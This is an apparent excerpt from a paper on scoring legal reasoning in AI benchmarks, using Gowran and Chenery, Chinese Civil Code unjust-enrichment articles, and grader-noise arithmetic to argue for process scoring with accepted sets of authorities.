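Grading legal reasoning costs far more than checking answers, and the graders make mistakes. The effort is worthwhile only if a right result with bad reasons is worth less than the same result with good ones. The argument that it is worth less has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that reaches a right answer by unsound reasoning will get other cases wrong.
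2. People who use a legal answer rely on its reasons as well as its result.
3. Courts and agencies owe the parties reasons for their decisions.
4. A benchmark of legal reasoning should therefore not give full credit for the result alone.

### Testing the argument

The appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs illustrates the premise about other cases. A model that applies the 30-day rule instead of the 60-day one gets the wrong result only for appeals filed from day 31 to day 60. A benchmark could reveal the error with a question about an appeal filed in that period, without anyone reading the model's reasoning.

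More varied questions can therefore catch some of the faulty reasoning that process scoring would catch, and their answers are easier to check. But the benchmark's makers have to foresee a mistake to write a question that exposes it. If they build the benchmark from real judgments, they are also limited to the facts that occurred and the outcome the court reached. Reading the reasoning can reveal a wrong rule that nobody thought to test for.

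A reliable method can also come with a bad explanation. An experienced court clerk might get every filing deadline right and still name the wrong subsection when asked why. Models may do something similar. When Liao told models that they could leave out article numbers, most citations disappeared and accuracy hardly changed. A faulty explanation is a warning about other cases only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers could test this by changing the facts of each case and checking whether models err more often where their original explanation was faulty.

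Whether people need the reasons depends on what they do with the answer. A company that sorts thousands of contracts by whether they contain an arbitration clause needs only accurate labels, and an insurer that wants to know how many lawsuits it will lose needs only good predictions. Outcome scoring suits both. Taranukhin and Shwartz also consider the user when deciding which statements need checking. In a tool for the public, a statement needs checking if a reasonable lay user might act differently because of it. In a tool for lawyers, it needs checking if a lawyer would have to cite authority for it in a memorandum or brief. By this test, a wrong article number may not matter to someone deciding whether to call a lawyer, but it matters to the lawyer who drafts the claim.

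Even a lay user may need more than the result, because its value can depend on the details of the law. Under Article 986 of China's Civil Code, in the English translation published by China Daily, people who neither knew nor had reason to know that a benefit they received had no legal basis owe nothing once the benefit is gone. Under Article 987, people who knew or should have known may have to return the benefit and also compensate for losses. A man who hears that he can reclaim child support might therefore recover everything or very little, depending on what the recipient knew and whether the money is gone.

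Someone could accept all three premises and still object that process scores are too unreliable to use. Suppose two models each give 400 right answers, and the reasoning is sound in 80% of one model's answers and 60% of the other's. If a grader approves sound reasoning at rate a and unsound reasoning at rate b, then on average

$$\text{measured gap}=(a-b)\times\text{true gap}$$

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.90, the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the test could easily rank the models in the wrong order. If b were 0.30, the measured gap would be 13 points with a standard error of 3, and the ranking would be fairly reliable. The objection is a good one against weak graders, but it does not rule out process scoring in general. It is also a reason to report the reasoning and answer scores separately, so that noise in the reasoning score does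 not make the result for answers less precise.

### A wrong reason in court and in an agency

A duty to give reasons does not settle what happens when the reasons are wrong. American law treats courts and agencies differently in that situation.

The rule for courts appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937). A shareholder named Gowran had received a dividend in preferred stock, and the company acquired the stock from him about three months later for $53,371.50. The government wanted to tax this sum as income and gave three reasons in turn:

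- **The company had redeemed the stock, which made the payment a taxable dividend.** The Board of Tax Appeals, which first heard the dispute, concluded that the transaction was a sale instead.
- **The stock dividend was itself taxable, because it changed Gowran's share in the company.** The Board accepted this and upheld the tax. The Supreme Court later held that it was wrong, because a statute exempted all stock dividends.
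- **Gowran had paid nothing for the stock, so the whole sale price was profit.** The government raised this only on appeal, and the Supreme Court accepted it.

The Supreme Court held that the Board's decision should stand because the Board had reached the right result, though for a wrong reason. The Court said it was settled that an appellate court must affirm a correct decision even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason." Because the winning theory was new, the Court also let Gowran ask the lower court for a chance to prove further facts. The Court restated the rule in *J. E. Riley Investment Co. v. Commissioner* in 1940.

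In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to rescue an agency's decision in the same way. While the Commission was reviewing plans to reorganize a company that owned water, gas and electric utilities, the company's officers and directors bought 12,407 preferred shares, which would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The Commission accepted that they had bought openly and at a fair price. It still required them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, because it believed principles already established by the courts barred such purchases.

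The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such rule. The Commission then defended its order on another ground, its own experience of how managers can exploit a reorganization. The Court accepted that the Commission might have been able to restrict the purchases for that reason, but would not uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not used when it issued the order.

The Court also explained that it treats lower courts differently because an appellate court has the authority to supply the correct legal ground itself, so sending the case back just to get the same result would be wasteful. But whether managers should be free to trade during a reorganization was a policy question, and Congress had given such questions to the Commission, so judges could not answer it on the Commission's behalf. Similarly, if a judgment depends on a fact that only a jury can find, and no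 jury has found it, an appellate court has no authority to find it instead.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the opinion, put it more bluntly in a U.S. Supreme Court paper from January 1943, writing that unless the case went back to the Commission, court review would simply mean "rubber stamping" what the Commission did. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that courts uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and offers a constitutional explanation for why they treat agencies differently. Friendly (1969), in *Chenery Revisited*, concludes that the decisions applying *Chenery* contain three separate principles of review.

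Insisting on the right reasons did not help the managers in the end. The Commission reached the same result, this time relying on the standards in the statute, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947. That outcome gives some support to Justice Hugo Black, who had complained in his 1943 dissent that the Court was only making the Commission "use more words". But the new order rested on the Commission's own judgment under the statute, which a court could now review.

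### Which case a model's answer resembles

A model's answer is like the decision in *Gowran* in that a reviewer can replace a bad reason with a good one and keep the result. A lawyer reviewing the answer can do this because no law gives a model sole authority over any question. In the Veterans Affairs example, the lawyer can substitute the 60-day rule, and the advice about day 20 still holds.

An appellate court decides whether a result should stand for the parties, and it can affirm a judgment while rejecting all of the lower court's reasoning. A benchmark, though, measures the ability of whoever produced the answer. A model that needs a lawyer to find the right law has shown less ability than one that finds it unaided, even if the client gets the same advice. *Gowran* therefore helps to decide whether a client can use an answer, but it doesn't justify giving the model full marks.

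*Chenery* offers a better rule for graders, which is to assess a response on the grounds it gives. When GPT-6 Astra, as the judge model, credited a solution with an equation the solution did not contain, it supplied the missing reason itself. The comparison with *Chenery* is closest when a model plays a judge or an official and the law leaves it a choice, so the grader cannot derive the result from the law alone. If the model awards damages without explaining the amount, nobody can tell whether it weighed the right factors.

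Yang and colleagues go further in support of their LawThinker system, writing that a judgment based on an inapplicable statute may be overturned on appeal even if its outcome is correct. They cite no source. The claim is too broad for American federal courts, because *Gowran* requires an appellate court to affirm when the right law supports the same result on the established facts. The claim would hold where the right law depends on facts that have not been established.

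But Yang and colleagues are writing about China, where neither American case applies. In *民事诉讼法律审的功能及构造*, an article on appeals over points of law in Chinese civil cases, Zhang Weiping (张卫平, 2005) proposed that a legal error should justify such an appeal only if it was causally linked to the result. That was a proposal for reform, so it doesn't show what Chinese courts do.

Chinese law on official decisions is more lenient than the claim might suggest. *行政行为程序瑕疵的指正* (Yang Dengfeng 杨登峰, 2017) describes several ways courts can respond to procedural defects in these decisions. Courts generally revoke a decision that breached a legally required procedure. If the breach was minor and had no real effect on the plaintiff's rights, the court declares the decision unlawful but leaves it in force. For some defects, courts only point out the problem in their reasons and still treat the decision as lawful.

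These rules concern procedural faults by agencies, so they do not determine what happens to a civil judgment that cites the wrong statute. They do show that Chinese law does not invalidate a decision for every legal fault. Yang and colleagues could more safely claim that a judgment citing the wrong statute is open to challenge, but that the challenge may fail if the right statute supports the same result.

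### When several reasons are valid

Judges who agree on a result can disagree about the reasons, and a judge may write a concurring opinion to give different ones. In the 1947 *Chenery* decision, according to Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation*, Justice Harold Burton concurred in the ruling but did not join the majority opinion. If a benchmark question asks what the court held, only the majority's reasons are correct, but if it asks how the case should be decided and why, an argument from a concurring opinion may be just as sound.

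Different provisions can also overlap, as Articles 122 and 985 do. In the translation published by China Daily, which is for reference only, they compare as follows:

| | Article 122 | Article 985 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the code | Chapter on civil-law rights | Chapter on unjust enrichment |
| Condition | Someone gains unjustly at another's expense, without a legal cause | Someone gains unjustly, without a legal basis, and another person suffers a loss |
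| Remedy | Restitution | Return of the benefit |
| Exceptions | None stated | The payment performed a moral obligation, paid a debt early, or came from someone who knew there was no debt |

On this wording, both articles could support the child-support claim. The man lost the money and the recipient gained it. If he is not the father and had no other duty to support the child, there was no legal basis for the payments. That satisfies Article 122 and the main rule in Article 985.

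None of the exceptions clearly applies. The man did not know that he owed nothing, and he was not paying a real debt early. The mother could argue that he had a moral obligation to a child he had treated as his own. But he paid because he mistakenly believed he was the father, and a court would have to decide whether the moral-obligation exception covers such a payment. A full answer should consider this argument. Article 985 is therefore arguably the more useful citation, since Article 122 does not mention the exceptions.

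Yang and colleagues do not explain in their example why Article 985 would not apply. Chinese courts may have a reason that the text does not state. If they don't, the response reached the right result on a valid ground, and a benchmark with Article 122 as its only gold authority would wrongly count it as unsound. The general point about inapplicable law holds without this example, because the 30-day deadline plainly does not govern an appeal against a federal agency.

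Other provisions might also support repayment, but the man would have to prove different things. He could claim for a wrongful act under Article 120 if the mother had deliberately deceived him. Scottish Legal News reports that an English judge awarded a man £100,000 in repaid maintenance after finding that his former wife had been deceitful about whose sperm she had used for IVF. Articles 121 and 979 of the Chinese code let people recover necessary expenses if they look after someone else's affairs without a duty to do so. That suggests a claim against the biological father, but it would be difficult because the man thought he was supporting his own child.

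Even the result can vary where judges have discretion. When a court decides someone's liability for harming interests such as another person's reputation or privacy, Article 998 requires it to consider both people's occupations, how far the effects spread, the degree of fault, and the purpose, method and consequences of the act. Two judges could weigh these factors carefully and award different amounts, and a benchmark with one gold figure would mark one of them wrong. The reasoning may be easier to grade than the result in such cases, because a grader can use a rubric to check whether the response considers each factor.

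### How a benchmark can allow for valid alternatives

One remedy is to use only cases in which the law fixes the result, as LEGIT does. This makes the outcome score fairer, but more than one argument may still be valid. The child-support question, for example, may have a single correct answer that two or more articles support. The restriction also excludes discretionary decisions, such as most of those under Article 998, so a high score is little evidence of how a model would handle them.

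Partial credit can distinguish a near miss from a useless citation. For each legal claim, Taranukhin and Shwartz would record how well the authority supports it:

- **Direct support:** the authority states the claim, and its conditions are met.
- **Inferential support:** the claim follows by a stated legal inference, for example from a definition or an exception.
- **Partial support:** the authority supports only a narrower claim, or only one of the required conditions.
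- **No support:** the authority contradicts the claim, does not address it, or does not apply to the case.
- **Unsettled:** reasonable authorities conflict, or none settles the point.

These labels are hard to turn into points. If a right answer based on the wrong law earns half a point, a model that always answers this way scores 50%, the same as a model that is fully right half the time and completely wrong the other half. A client would face very different risks from the two. Publishing the number of responses under each label shows this difference. Taranukhin and Shwartz also propose vetoes. On a high-risk question, a response that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law would get no credit for how it handled the question, however helpful the rest was.

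A more direct remedy for overlapping provisions is to accept a set of authorities. Taranukhin and Shwartz include a field for "acceptable authorities" in their proposed format for benchmark questions. Liao, whose program accepted only one gold authority per question, suggests that common-law and open-ended questions may need such sets or expert marking. Listing both Article 122 and Article 985 would take almost no effort and remove the dispute over the child-support response.

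A longer list of accepted authorities is also easier to match by chance. A response that cites two articles at random from 20 plausible ones has a 10% chance of including the gold authority if there is only one, but a 28% chance of including at least one if there are three. In Liao's test, more responses cited the gold authority along with other provisions than cited it alone, for every model and in both areas of law. A benchmark that accepts several authorities should therefore also report what share of a response's citations are on the list. It should also set separate conditions for each authority, because a response that relies on Article 120 should have to identify a wrongful act, while one that relies on Article 985 should not.

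Benchmark makers could find these alternatives by asking several experts to analyze each case independently. If one in five experts would choose a particular valid argument, a panel of three has a 49% chance of including it (1 − 0.8³), a panel of five has a 67% chance, and a panel of ten has an 89% chance. Even a large panel would miss some valid arguments, and experts with similar training may overlook the same ones. When experts disagree, someone also has to decide whether both arguments are valid or one expert has made a mistake.

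It would probably be cheaper to start with a few references and have lawyers read the correct answers whose reasoning matches none of them. Any valid argument they find could be added to the accepted set for later tests. The lawyers would also need to check a sample of the matches, because a response can cite an accepted article and still misapply it.
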